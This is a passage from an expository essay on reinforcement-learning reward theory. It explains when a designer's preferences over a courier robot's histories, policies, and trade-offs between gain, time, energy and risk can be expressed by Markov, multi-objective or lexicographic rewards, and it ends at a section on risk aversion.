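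The designer can fix this example by making "stay for ever" the reference policy. The robot then loses 1 when it first leaves and nothing otherwise, which is what she wants. But if she must also use a fixed discount factor of 0.99, she has to divide the penalty at step $t$ by $0.99^t$ to make up for the discounting, so the penalty for leaving after 1,000 steps must be about 23,000. Armstrong uses a different example to show that a bounded utility can need an unbounded reward. His construction guarantees the right total if the utility function "asymptotically ignores the future", which means that after a long enough history the agent's remaining choices make almost no difference.

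Armstrong adds that the equivalence is exact only for an agent whose probabilities are exactly right. This is less of a problem in a run of known length, because mistaken intermediate estimates also cancel and only the final estimate has to be correct. Getting that estimate right can still be difficult if the utility depends on something the agent can't see.

### What a Markov reward needs

A Markov reward is the same for the same transition, whatever came before. It therefore can't represent the preferences of a designer who wants to give a robot a bonus for its third delivery of the day, because her ranking of futures depends on the past. Let $A$ be a long trip that ends in one delivery, and $B$ an early return to the charger. She prefers $B$ if the robot has made no deliveries, but $A$ if it has made two, because $A$ would then earn the bonus.

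Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such preferences with an axiom called memorylessness. For every transition $t$, and all lotteries $A$ and $B$ over what comes after it,

$$A \succsim B \iff t\cdot A \succsim t\cdot B.$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. If putting $t$ in front never changes the ranking of futures, then $u(t\cdot h)$, viewed as a function of the future $h$, represents the same preferences as $u(h)$. By the uniqueness result, the two can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Call the constant $r(t)$ and the multiple $m(t)$, and the result is

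$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h).$$

The designer now needs two numbers for each transition, a reward and a multiplier, instead of one for each run. The multiplier can be any positive number. If it is 2 for collecting a parcel, all later rewards count double. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, because its discount factors never exceed 1.

Bowling and colleagues build that limit into an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. In words, putting $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the designer's preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of futures. Preferences only give an order, so the axiom has to express strength through lotteries. If $t\cdot A$ beats $t\cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $A$ beats $B$, then

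$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1+\gamma(t)$ turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery. The axiom is that the designer is indifferent between the two:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

When $\gamma(t)=1$, both lotteries are fair coin flips. Let $t$ be a minute at a red light, $A$ a busy afternoon and $B$ a quiet one. In the first flip, heads gives the red light and then the busy afternoon, and tails gives the quiet afternoon without the light. In the second, heads gives the busy afternoon without the light, and tails gives the red light and then the quiet afternoon. Both flips give an even chance of each afternoon and of the light, so indifference means the designer doesn't care which afternoon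 the delay falls on. This is the same kind of test as the pair of coin flips for additive independence, with "the next step" and "the rest of the run" in place of gain, time and energy.

A designer with impatient customers would rather have the delay on the quiet afternoon, so she fails the test for $\gamma(t)=1$. Her preferences might still satisfy the axiom with a smaller $\gamma(t)$, but only if the red light shrinks the gap between every pair of futures by the same proportion.

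### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a designer's preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a utility function with $u(\varepsilon)=0$, a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

To derive the recursion from the axiom, let $A$ be the history $h$ and $B$ the empty history. The indifference becomes $u(t\cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, so the reward for $t$ is the utility of a run that consists of $t$ alone. Conversely, the recursion implies that $u(t\cdot h) - \gamma(t)u(h) = r(t)$ for every $h$. Equating the left side for two different futures and rearranging gives the axiom.

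Applying the recursion repeatedly to a run of three steps gives

$$u(t_1t_2t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3),$$

which is a discounted sum whose discount can vary from step to step. A constant $\gamma(t)$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, $\gamma(t)=1$ gives a plain sum, and $\gamma(t)=0$ ends the task, since nothing after $t$ counts. The discount is thus part of the designer's preferences, and an engineer who changes it to make training easier may also change the goal.

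The rewards are unique up to a positive multiple. Unlike utilities, they can't be shifted by a constant, because a run with no steps must be worth 0. This is why adding 2 to every minute's reward could turn a courier that hurried into one that never delivered.

In principle, the theorem also greatly reduces the designer's work. To use Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, she ranks each transition on its own, each transition twice in a row, and the empty history, and gives break-even probabilities between them. With 1,000 transitions, she judges 2,001 short histories. If one delivery is worth 2 and two in a row are worth 3.8, the discount after a delivery is $3.8/2 - 1 = 0.9$. (The formula fails for a transition worth exactly 0, for which she would have to consider a different continuation.) Some of the histories she has to judge are impossible, such as two deliveries in a row by a robot that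 carries one parcel. The algorithm also assumes that her preferences satisfy the axioms, so it won't detect a bonus for the third delivery.

The theorem covers lotteries over finite histories. To rank policies that run indefinitely, Bowling and colleagues assume that the designer prefers policy A to policy B if, beyond some number of steps, she always prefers the histories A has produced so far to those B has produced. Without discounting, a policy that earns more per step on average eventually has a total reward that stays higher, so this rule also covers goals about long-run averages.

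### Stronger and weaker conditions

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and derived a discount that can depend on the state and action. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh built on that work with a series of axioms, each stronger than the last.

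Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom leads to a plain sum of rewards. Memorylessness requires only that a common beginning doesn't affect the ranking of two futures. Additivity requires that replacing one common beginning with another doesn't affect the ranking even when each future is only one prize in a larger lottery. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with $\gamma(t)=1$ for every $t$.

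The strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, applies to a designer who cares only about where a run starts and ends. Her utility for a run is $\phi$ of the last state minus $\phi$ of the first, where $\phi$ is a function of states called a potential. The telescoping reward is then Markov, because the change in utility at each step is $\phi$ of the new state minus $\phi$ of the old one.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Form of the utility function |
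|---|---|
| None | Any $u(h)$ |
| Memorylessness | $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)u(h)$, with $m(t)>0$ |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, with $0\le\gamma(t)\le 1$ |
| Additivity | $u(h)=\sum r(t)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | $u(h)=\phi(\text{end})-\phi(\text{start})$ |

Bowling and colleagues also state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if $\gamma(t)$ can be any nonnegative number. The equivalence fails at zero because a multiplier of zero makes all futures after $t$ equally good, whereas memorylessness requires $t$ to preserve every strict preference. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix this by rewording memorylessness to allow terminal events, after which all futures are equally good.

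*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also covers the designer who won't accept any risk to a pedestrian for the sake of money. She rejects continuity, but if she keeps the other three axioms, her utilities are lists of numbers that she compares in dictionary order, so the second entry matters only if the first entries tie. For the courier, the first entry could be the chance of a run without an accident and the second the expected earnings. If she also satisfies the reworded memorylessness axiom, a recursion of the same form holds, with lists as rewards and matrices as multipliers.

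When there are finitely many policies to rank in a particular town, a single reward with a large enough penalty for accidents would still rank them in the designer's order. But the designer would need to know how large to make the penalty, and a new town might need a larger one.

### Goals stated as policies

The axioms above all concern preferences over histories, whereas Abel and colleagues begin with the agent's behaviour. They consider three ways to state a task in a known environment with finitely many states: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. An ordering of histories can express a task with a fallback, such as reaching the goal unharmed in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty. They show that each of the three ways can state a task, in some environment, that no Markov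 reward can express.

One counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot can stay in the depot or go out into the yard, where it can turn left or right. The designer accepts only the policy "stay in the depot, and turn left in the yard". A robot that stays in the depot never enters the yard, so under any reward this policy earns the same as "stay in the depot, and turn right in the yard".

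Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies lead to identical histories, and they assume that a designer ranks policies only by the histories they produce. Abel and colleagues note that one of Pitis's axioms also excludes preferences between policies with identical histories. Bowling and colleagues' reply seems fair, because a designer who cares which way the robot would turn in the yard presumably thinks it might end up there. If she includes that small chance in her model of the environment, the two policies lead to different histories, and a reward can assign them different values.

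The other counterexample is more serious. The robot passes two junctions, and at each it can turn left or right. The designer wants it to act differently at the two, so she accepts left-then-right and right-then-left and rejects the other two combinations. Write $L_1$ for the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on. Without discounting, she needs

$$L_1 + R_2 > L_1 + L_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_1 + L_2 > R_1 + R_2.$$

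The first inequality requires $R_2 > L_2$ and the second requires $L_2 > R_2$. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both second-junction rewards by the same number. Abel and colleagues show that changing how actions move the agent between states doesn't help either. A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the designer doesn't mind which direction the robot picks.

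Bowling and colleagues answer that these preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. Their printed argument considers only a left turn at the first junction, which isn't quite enough, because a designer who prefers right after left might prefer right whatever the first turn was. The contradiction appears when we also consider a right turn at the first junction. Her preference between the two second turns then reverses, and no non-negative $\gamma(t)$ can reverse a preference.

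This reply shows which axiom fails, but not that the designer is unreasonable. She might want the robot to visit the market on one leg and the harbour on the other so that both districts get some service. The first four axioms are arguably conditions of rational choice, but whether temporal γ-indifference holds depends largely on what the state includes. If the state includes the robot's first turn, a Markov reward can be 1 for a second turn that differs from the first and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues cite follow-up work by Abel and others that resolves the counterexample by enlarging the state in this way.

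If the designer only needs every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one, a Markov reward can sometimes work even when it can't score the acceptable ones equally. Suppose she accepts every combination of turns except right at both junctions. No Markov reward gives the three acceptable policies equal scores and the bad one a lower score. But a reward of 1 for each left turn gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 and the bad one 0.

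### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues give a method that takes a task and a fully known environment, determines whether a suitable Markov reward exists, and finds one if it does. A policy's score is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy is expected to visit that pair, with later visits discounted. The environment and the policy determine the visit counts, so only the rewards are unknown. Requiring one policy to outscore another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

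For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to check that they score equally and beat their unacceptable neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours. Checking neighbours is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by a series of single-state changes that never lower its score. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, such a series starting from an acceptable policy would have to pass through one of those unacceptable neighbours. That neighbour would then score at least as well as the acceptable policy, which contradicts the requirement that acceptable policies beat their unacceptable neighbours.

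The method's running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, but the input can be huge because a complete ordering of policies has an entry for each one. The method also requires rewards that can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

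Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies, normally two. They varied six features, including the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, and drew 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. The share of tasks with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different. It was clearly higher when those policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to score equally.

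These results show that the failures also occur outside hand-picked puzzles. They are much weaker evidence of how often a real designer would encounter one, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. The policies a designer accepts will often resemble each other, as when they all avoid the ice, and the experiments suggest that tasks with similar acceptable policies are easier to express.

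Another experiment compared a reward designed by the paper's algorithm with the usual reward for the four-by-three grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Moves went sideways 35 per cent of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious in the cells next to the fire, where they used a safe move at right angles to the direction they needed and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward, it fell slightly short of a perfect match on average. The difference is unsurprising because the designed reward was built from the acceptable policies.

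A reward can also work in one environment and fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which an action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it in the other. The task has a suitable reward in each environment, but one requires a higher reward for the first of two states and the other for the second, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both. A reward that also depends on the action would work in this example. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for those rewards too, but they don't prove it.

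### When the designer and the agent see different things

So far, a transition has consisted of the agent's own observation and action, as if the agent held the preferences itself. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of subjective goals. A designer usually observes what happens separately from the agent, which they call the case of objective goals. For example, the courier's camera shows a parcel on a doorstep, while its designer sees the energy bill and the customer's complaint.

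The theorem still applies if the designer's preferences over sequences of her own observations satisfy the five axioms. The reward is then a function of her latest observation. If her records include the day's delivery count, a bonus for the third delivery is a Markov reward for her, even if the robot has no counter and can't predict when the bonus will come.

In this version, the designer discounts each reward before sending it to the robot, multiplying it by the discounts for all her earlier observations. The robot maximises the plain sum of the rewards it receives, so it doesn't need to know the discounts, but the designer has to keep a running product of them.

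The theorem guarantees that the reward exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can earn much of it, because the robot has to choose its actions based on what it can see. If its camera can't distinguish a customer who is at home from one who is out, the robot can't act on the difference, however accurately the reward reflects it. A robot with a memory may do better by using earlier observations as clues.

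The designer's preferences in this setting are over what she observes, so two runs that look the same to her must get the same reward. If a wall is scuffed and nobody reports it, that run gets the same reward as an otherwise identical run without the scuff. A designer who wants the walls themselves to be clean needs a way to see them.

### Rewards as notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain how rewards relate to preferences using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. For example, an active sentence and its passive version differ in form but have the same meaning. Abel and Ho treat rewards as syntax and a preference ordering over policies as their meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until there is a rule for combining rewards into totals and a rule for ranking policies by those totals.

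The telescoping reward fits this description well, because rewarding the courier for every change in utility and giving it the whole reward at the end are two ways of writing the same goal. Abel and Ho's own example is potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. A runner who rewards herself for each improvement in her time must also penalise herself for getting slower, or she could collect endless rewards by alternately slowing down and speeding up.

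The comparison with language doesn't settle which goals a reward can express, and Abel and Ho rely on existing theorems for that. They overstate the 2021 result when they informally claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original proof shows this only for some environments. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because the designer can accept either action or both, and a Markov reward can express all three choices.

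Researchers like Markov rewards, even though other notations can express more, because they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. These methods depend on the recursion in the Markov reward theorem. Without that recursion, an algorithm may have to evaluate the same state separately for every history that leads to it.

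## Can one reward express trade-offs between gain, time and energy?

Engineers who care about several attributes often start with a separate reward for each, such as one for euros earned, one for minutes saved and one for watt-hours saved. Every policy then has a list of scores, and the designer needs a rule for ranking the lists. Scalarisation replaces the separate rewards and the rule with a single reward that ranks all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate showed that a single Markov reward can do this only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum.

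### Why it has to be a weighted sum

Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the separate Markov rewards, all with the same discount factor, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of $R_i$ under the policy $\pi$. The theorem states that if any single Markov reward ranks the policies in an environment as the rule does, then so does

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

for some fixed weights $w_i$. The weights can be any real numbers. If one of the rewards counts watt-hours used, for example, its weight should be negative.

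The theorem follows from the fact that a policy's score under any Markov reward is a linear function of its expected visit counts. The rule depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, so policies that match on all of these must tie, and a single reward that agrees with the rule must give them equal scores. A linear function that stays constant whenever $J_1, \dots, J_k$ do must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

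Skalse and Abate note that this result resembles a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group that has a utility function and whose members each have their own. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member's expected utility is the same in both, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. In the courier's case, attributes take the place of people. The reinforcement-learning version needs its own proof because a robot can have infinitely many histories, and the policies available in one town produce only some of the lotteries over them.

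The assumption that a designer is indifferent whenever the averages match doesn't hold for the designer with the multiplicative utility function. She preferred Flip A to Flip B although both had the same average gain, time and energy, so no rule based only on averages, linear or not, can represent her preferences.

### Four rules that fail

Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can express any of four rules that a designer might reasonably consider.

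A designer may give gain strict priority, ranking policies by average gain and using energy only to break ties. If the list of policies is finite, a large enough weight on gain reproduces this ranking. But a robot can also randomise, so the average gains of two policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Any positive weight on energy will outweigh some of these differences, and a weight of zero leaves the ties unbroken.

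The designer prefers the policy whose lowest score is highest. If a policy scores 2 on speed and 6 on energy saving, only an improvement in speed helps, and if the scores are reversed, only an improvement in energy saving helps. A weighted sum values an extra point of speed equally in both cases.

Policies can be ranked by how many thresholds they meet. A policy gets one point for earning at least 7 euros on average, one for taking at most 30 minutes, and one for using at most 50 watt-hours. Reducing the time from 31 to 30 minutes can then change the ranking, but reducing it by another ten minutes has no effect.

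A designer might want average energy saving to reach some floor and, beyond that, as much gain as possible. A weighted sum would have to switch at the floor from weighting only energy saving to weighting only gain.

In the degenerate cases, the rule has nothing to trade off. If every available policy already clears the floor, for example, the reward for gain is enough. A weighted sum can also express some rules that look nonlinear. Cubing a weighted sum, for instance, leaves the order of policies unchanged. But multiplying average speed by average energy saving generally gives an order that no weighted sum reproduces.

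*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 workshop paper that preceded Skalse and Abate's, presented these results as a disproof of the hypothesis. That seems too strong. The results disprove the hypothesis if a goal can be any ranking of policies and the reward must be Markov, but defenders of the hypothesis dispute the first condition.

### Average scores and single runs

Suppose the courier has three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on energy saving. Policy A races and scores (10, 0), policy B crawls and scores (0, 10), and policy C drives steadily and scores (4, 4). If speed has weight $w$ and energy saving has weight $1-w$, with neither weight negative, A is worth $10w$, B is worth $10(1-w)$ and C is worth 4. Either A or B is always worth at least 5, so no weighted sum ever selects C. (C can win if both weights are negative, but that reward favours slow and wasteful robots.)

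A designer who wants a compromise might find this frustrating, because the robot switches straight from B to A as she raises the weight on speed. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the problem as well known. A frontier is made up of the policies that can't be improved on one attribute without doing worse on another. Where it bends inwards, no choice of weights gives the policies there the highest reward.

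But the robot could toss a coin before each run to choose between A and B. Its average scores would be (5, 5), which beats C on both attributes. A designer who cares only about averages therefore has no reason to want C, but one who cares about individual runs does, because every run of the coin-flip policy is either very wasteful or very slow.

The rule "maximise the lower score" can be applied in either way:

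| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each run's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the totals for one run and $U$ is the rule for combining them, the middle column is $U(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \mathbb{E}[G_2])$, the utility of the expected totals. The last column is $\mathbb{E}[U(G_1, G_2)]$, the expected utility of the totals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, call these the "scalarised expected return" and the "expected scalarised return", where "return" means total reward. The two are equal when $U$ is a weighted sum, so an engineer who has only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them.

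Only the expected utility of the totals is an expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The utility of the expected totals violates independence. A and B both score 0, so independence requires a coin flip between them to tie with both, but the coin flip scores 5 under this rule. No assignment of utilities to single runs can reproduce these scores, because the coin flip's expected utility would be the average of A's and B's, which is 0.

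A history-dependent reward can therefore express the last column. The utility of a run is the lower of its two totals, and the reward at each step is the change in that utility. If the robot has 3 points for speed and 5 for energy saving, another speed point earns a reward of 1 and another energy point earns nothing. If it has 5 for speed and 3 for energy saving, the reverse is true. Augmenting the robot's state with the two running totals makes this reward Markov.

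Vamplew and colleagues accept that an augmented state works but object to it on practical grounds. They consider a designer who wants to maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold by the end of the run. The second total might pass the threshold and later drop below it, so they would give no reward until the run is over, which makes learning slow. And since the robot has to track each total anyway, they ask why it shouldn't learn from the separate rewards directly. The reward doesn't have to wait until the end, because a reward for changes in utility can be given when the robot passes the threshold and taken back if it drops below. Many steps would still earn no reward, though, so their practical objection stands. As they acknowledge, slow learning doesn't contradict Silver and co-workers' hypothesis that reward is enough.

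Skalse and Abate suggest that a Markov reward can't express the best-worst-score rule because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This explains the per-run version well, but they define the rule on averages, where memory doesn't help. From a given starting point, a stationary policy that randomises can match the expected visit counts of any policy with a memory. A single Markov reward fails on the averaged version because it can't make a randomised policy better than all the deterministic ones.

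### When would a designer care about averages?

A designer might prefer the coin flip to C because she cares about the robot's results over a month rather than in any single run, so the outcome she values is a whole month. Suppose the robot tosses its coin before each of 100 runs, and she values a month at the lower of its two average scores. The coin usually won't land exactly 50 times on each side, so the expected value is about 4.6 instead of 5, which is still better than the 4 from C. The coin flip beats C when there are 16 or more runs. If the robot alternates between A and B instead, the month is worth exactly 5.

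An ordinary expected utility over months thus gives nearly the same result as the rule on averages, without violating independence. The reward has to depend on the month's totals so far, which requires a long but simple memory.

A designer who wants to maximise the utility of expected totals can also do so without combining them into a single reward. Skalse and Abate sketch a method for any smooth rule $U$. It estimates $J_1, \dots, J_k$ separately, calculates how small changes to the policy would affect $U(J_1, \dots, J_k)$, and changes the policy in the direction that raises it. The best-worst-score rule is not smooth where the two scores are equal, so they suggest a smoothed version. Reinforcement learning can therefore optimise some objectives that, by their theorem, a single Markov reward cannot express.

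### An energy limit that holds on average

Engineers often treat energy as a limit instead of a cost. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while the expected totals of others have to stay above fixed bounds. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that this way of ranking lotteries can violate independence. In courier terms, the robot turns left or right at each of two junctions, and its route determines its gain and how much of its energy budget is left:

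| Route | Gain | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants as much gain as possible, provided that the energy left is at least 0 on average. Plan X is a coin flip between right-left and right-right, with an average gain of 0.5 and an average of 0 energy left. Plan Y is always left-left, with a gain of 1 and −1 energy left. The designer prefers X because Y breaks the energy limit.

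Now suppose there is an even chance that snow will force the robot to take right-right whatever its plan. The average gain becomes 0.25 with X and 0.5 with Y, and the average energy left becomes 0.5 with X and 0 with Y. Both plans are now within the limit and Y earns more, so she prefers Y. This reversal violates independence, because the snow is equally likely and has the same effect under either plan.

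The example also shows why a penalty for energy use can't replace the limit. The best policy within the limit takes a profitable route half the time and right-right the other half, for an average gain of 0.5. Suppose the single reward is gain plus $\lambda$ times the energy left. A profitable route is then worth $1-\lambda$ and right-right is worth $\lambda$. The robot uses too much energy on every run if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and never earns anything if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At 0.5, the half-and-half policy and the policy that uses too much energy on every run are both optimal.

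A limit on the expected total is less strict than it sounds, since it allows half the runs to go over budget. A battery's capacity, for example, limits every run, not just the average. If the limit applies to every run, the designer can assign a low utility to any run that exceeds it, and her preferences can then satisfy all four axioms. If her energy contract has a monthly cap, she can likewise assign a low utility to any month that exceeds it. A limit on the expected total, by contrast, breaks independence, and it seems popular largely because it is mathematically convenient.

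### Lists of rewards

Another approach is to keep the rewards separate. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) begins with an autonomous vehicle that should save both time and fuel, and asks when a designer needs more than one reward. In Miura's setup, a policy is acceptable if the expected total of each reward meets a set minimum.

In one of Miura's examples, a robot has to turn different ways at two junctions, a task that no single Markov reward can express. The robot shuttles between the junctions for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each right turn earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The discounted number of right turns is 0 for a robot that always turns left, 10 for one that always turns right, and about 4.7 or 5.3 for the two acceptable policies. With a floor of 2 on the first reward and −8 on the second, a policy passes if this total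 is between 2 and 8, so the two acceptable policies pass and the other two fail.

Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some list of rewards can separate them from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same expected visit counts as an unacceptable one. The list never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, but this limit can be high. In an environment with 81 deterministic policies, two of them acceptable, it is 79. Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards, which divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them within each group.

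The floors also accept policies they should rule out. For example, a robot that tosses a coin once and then either always turns left or always turns right makes 5 discounted right turns on average, so it passes, although the designer would reject either kind of run. Miura acknowledges that these sets of acceptable policies can be seen as violating independence. For this task, the single reward for each change of direction does better than the list, because the coin-tossing robot never changes direction and so gets no reward.

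A designer who gives up only the continuity axiom can use lexicographic rewards, which are lists compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a two-entry version from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. If the designer's preferences among safe outcomes satisfy the usual axioms, the list needs only the probability of safety and the expected utility given safety.

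Under Shakerinava and colleagues' assumptions about discounting, a lexicographic problem has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. A constrained problem may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained problems violate but lexicographic problems satisfy.

In their path-planning example, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses an unsafe region. With a penalty for risk, the agent cuts through part of the region to save distance, while with lexicographic rewards it goes all the way round. A constraint can produce either path, depending on how much risk it allows.

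Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic rewards suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon. One application they suggest is to put reaching a goal first and saving time second. Taken literally, this would have the courier accept an hour's delay for a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of delivering the parcel. A robot also has to estimate these chances, and two estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so time would hardly ever affect its choice. An earlier algorithm they cite allows some slack in the higher priorities, but this is close to setting floors for them, and floors on averages caused the trouble with independence. In any case, few designers would want a strict order among gain, time and energy.

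### Which is the special case?

"Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. It treats multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues report that Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

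Vamplew and colleagues reply that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so any method that handles lists also handles single rewards, whereas collapsing a list into one number loses information. This is true of the rewards, but a list alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. If three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), choosing between them requires a rule for comparing the scores. If that rule is to maximise the expected utility of the totals, a single history-dependent reward can express it. Lists can express more only when the rule is of another kind, such as one that sets a minimum for an average score.

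Many of Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are practical. They expect designers to find separate rewards easier to specify. A robot that tracks each attribute can explain that it turned left because doing so took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. It can also adapt more quickly if fuel prices rise. However, multi-objective methods generally need more computation. Vamplew and colleagues concede that the difficulty of specifying a reward isn't an argument against a theoretical hypothesis, but someone building a robot could reasonably care more about that difficulty than about the theorems.

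Vamplew and colleagues also conclude from biology that a single reward signal couldn't combine an animal's many drives, because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because total reward adds up consequences over a whole run, so a meal tomorrow can be weighed against pain now. They also note that the brain values food more highly when the animal is hungry, so the trade-off between drives keeps changing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* is also sceptical that one reward can capture biological goals, but it grants that the state can account for such changes. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, the reward for food can depend on it.

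That paper argues that drives have lethal limits, so they act more like minimum requirements than like quantities to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget" faces a constrained problem, and the constraint violates independence. However, the lethal limits apply to each life rather than to an average over lives, and a limit on each life is compatible with expected utility. The argument holds only if animals treat average risk as a budget, so that risk doesn't matter below the limit and is unacceptable above it. The paper's neuroscience evidence, such as dopamine neurons that respond to different features of a reward, is about how brains represent value and doesn't show that animals rank gambles this way.

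The paper also argues that completeness fails for evolution, because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. That may be right, but the courier's designer, unlike evolution, has to choose a delivery policy.

### Does the designer already have one number?

Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and ask whether a single number can really capture those trade-offs. They answer that a list of rewards can express more than a single reward only if we drop at least one axiom. A designer who accepts the axioms has a utility function, which assigns one number to every run, however many attributes affect that number.

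This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't help the designer find the number. The number is assigned to a whole run and needn't be a weighted sum of anything. With only the first four axioms, the reward that produces it may have to depend on the entire history. A designer who sets a fixed penalty for each minute and each watt-hour therefore assumes much more than the axioms do.

The argument doesn't apply to a designer who rejects one of its axioms, so it matters whether rejecting independence is reasonable. Suppose she judges the courier by the lower of its average scores, so she prefers the coin flip between A and B, worth 5, to C, worth 4. If the coin lands on A, the coming run is worth 0 by her rule and C is still worth 4, so she wants to switch to C. The same is true if it lands on B. If she can switch, she always ends up with C, which she ranked below the coin flip. To stick to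 her original plan, she has to let a run that won't happen affect how she judges the one that will.

If she answers that other runs will make up for this one, then she cares about the whole series of runs, and a utility function over series can represent that without violating independence.

Her position is stronger when the scores belong to people. If two customers want the last delivery slot of the day, many people think tossing a coin is fairer than choosing one of them, even if they consider the two outcomes equally good. Independence rules out this preference if the outcomes record only who got the slot. The designer can keep the axiom by counting the toss as part of the history, so that a reward can be higher for a delivery after a fair toss than for the same delivery without one. Vamplew and colleagues are right that decisions with several stakeholders involve several objectives, and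 a weighted sum of averages is hardest to defend in these cases. The fairness objection doesn't apply to trade-offs between time and energy, because they aren't people who could be treated unfairly.

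## Can one reward express aversion to risk?

Gain, time and energy can be measured in a single run, but risk can't, because it depends on the probabilities of different outcomes. A designer who dislikes risk therefore can't give it a weight in the reward as she does with energy. Her aversion is instead expressed by a utility function that rises more slowly as gain increases.

### Aversion to risk as a bend in the curve

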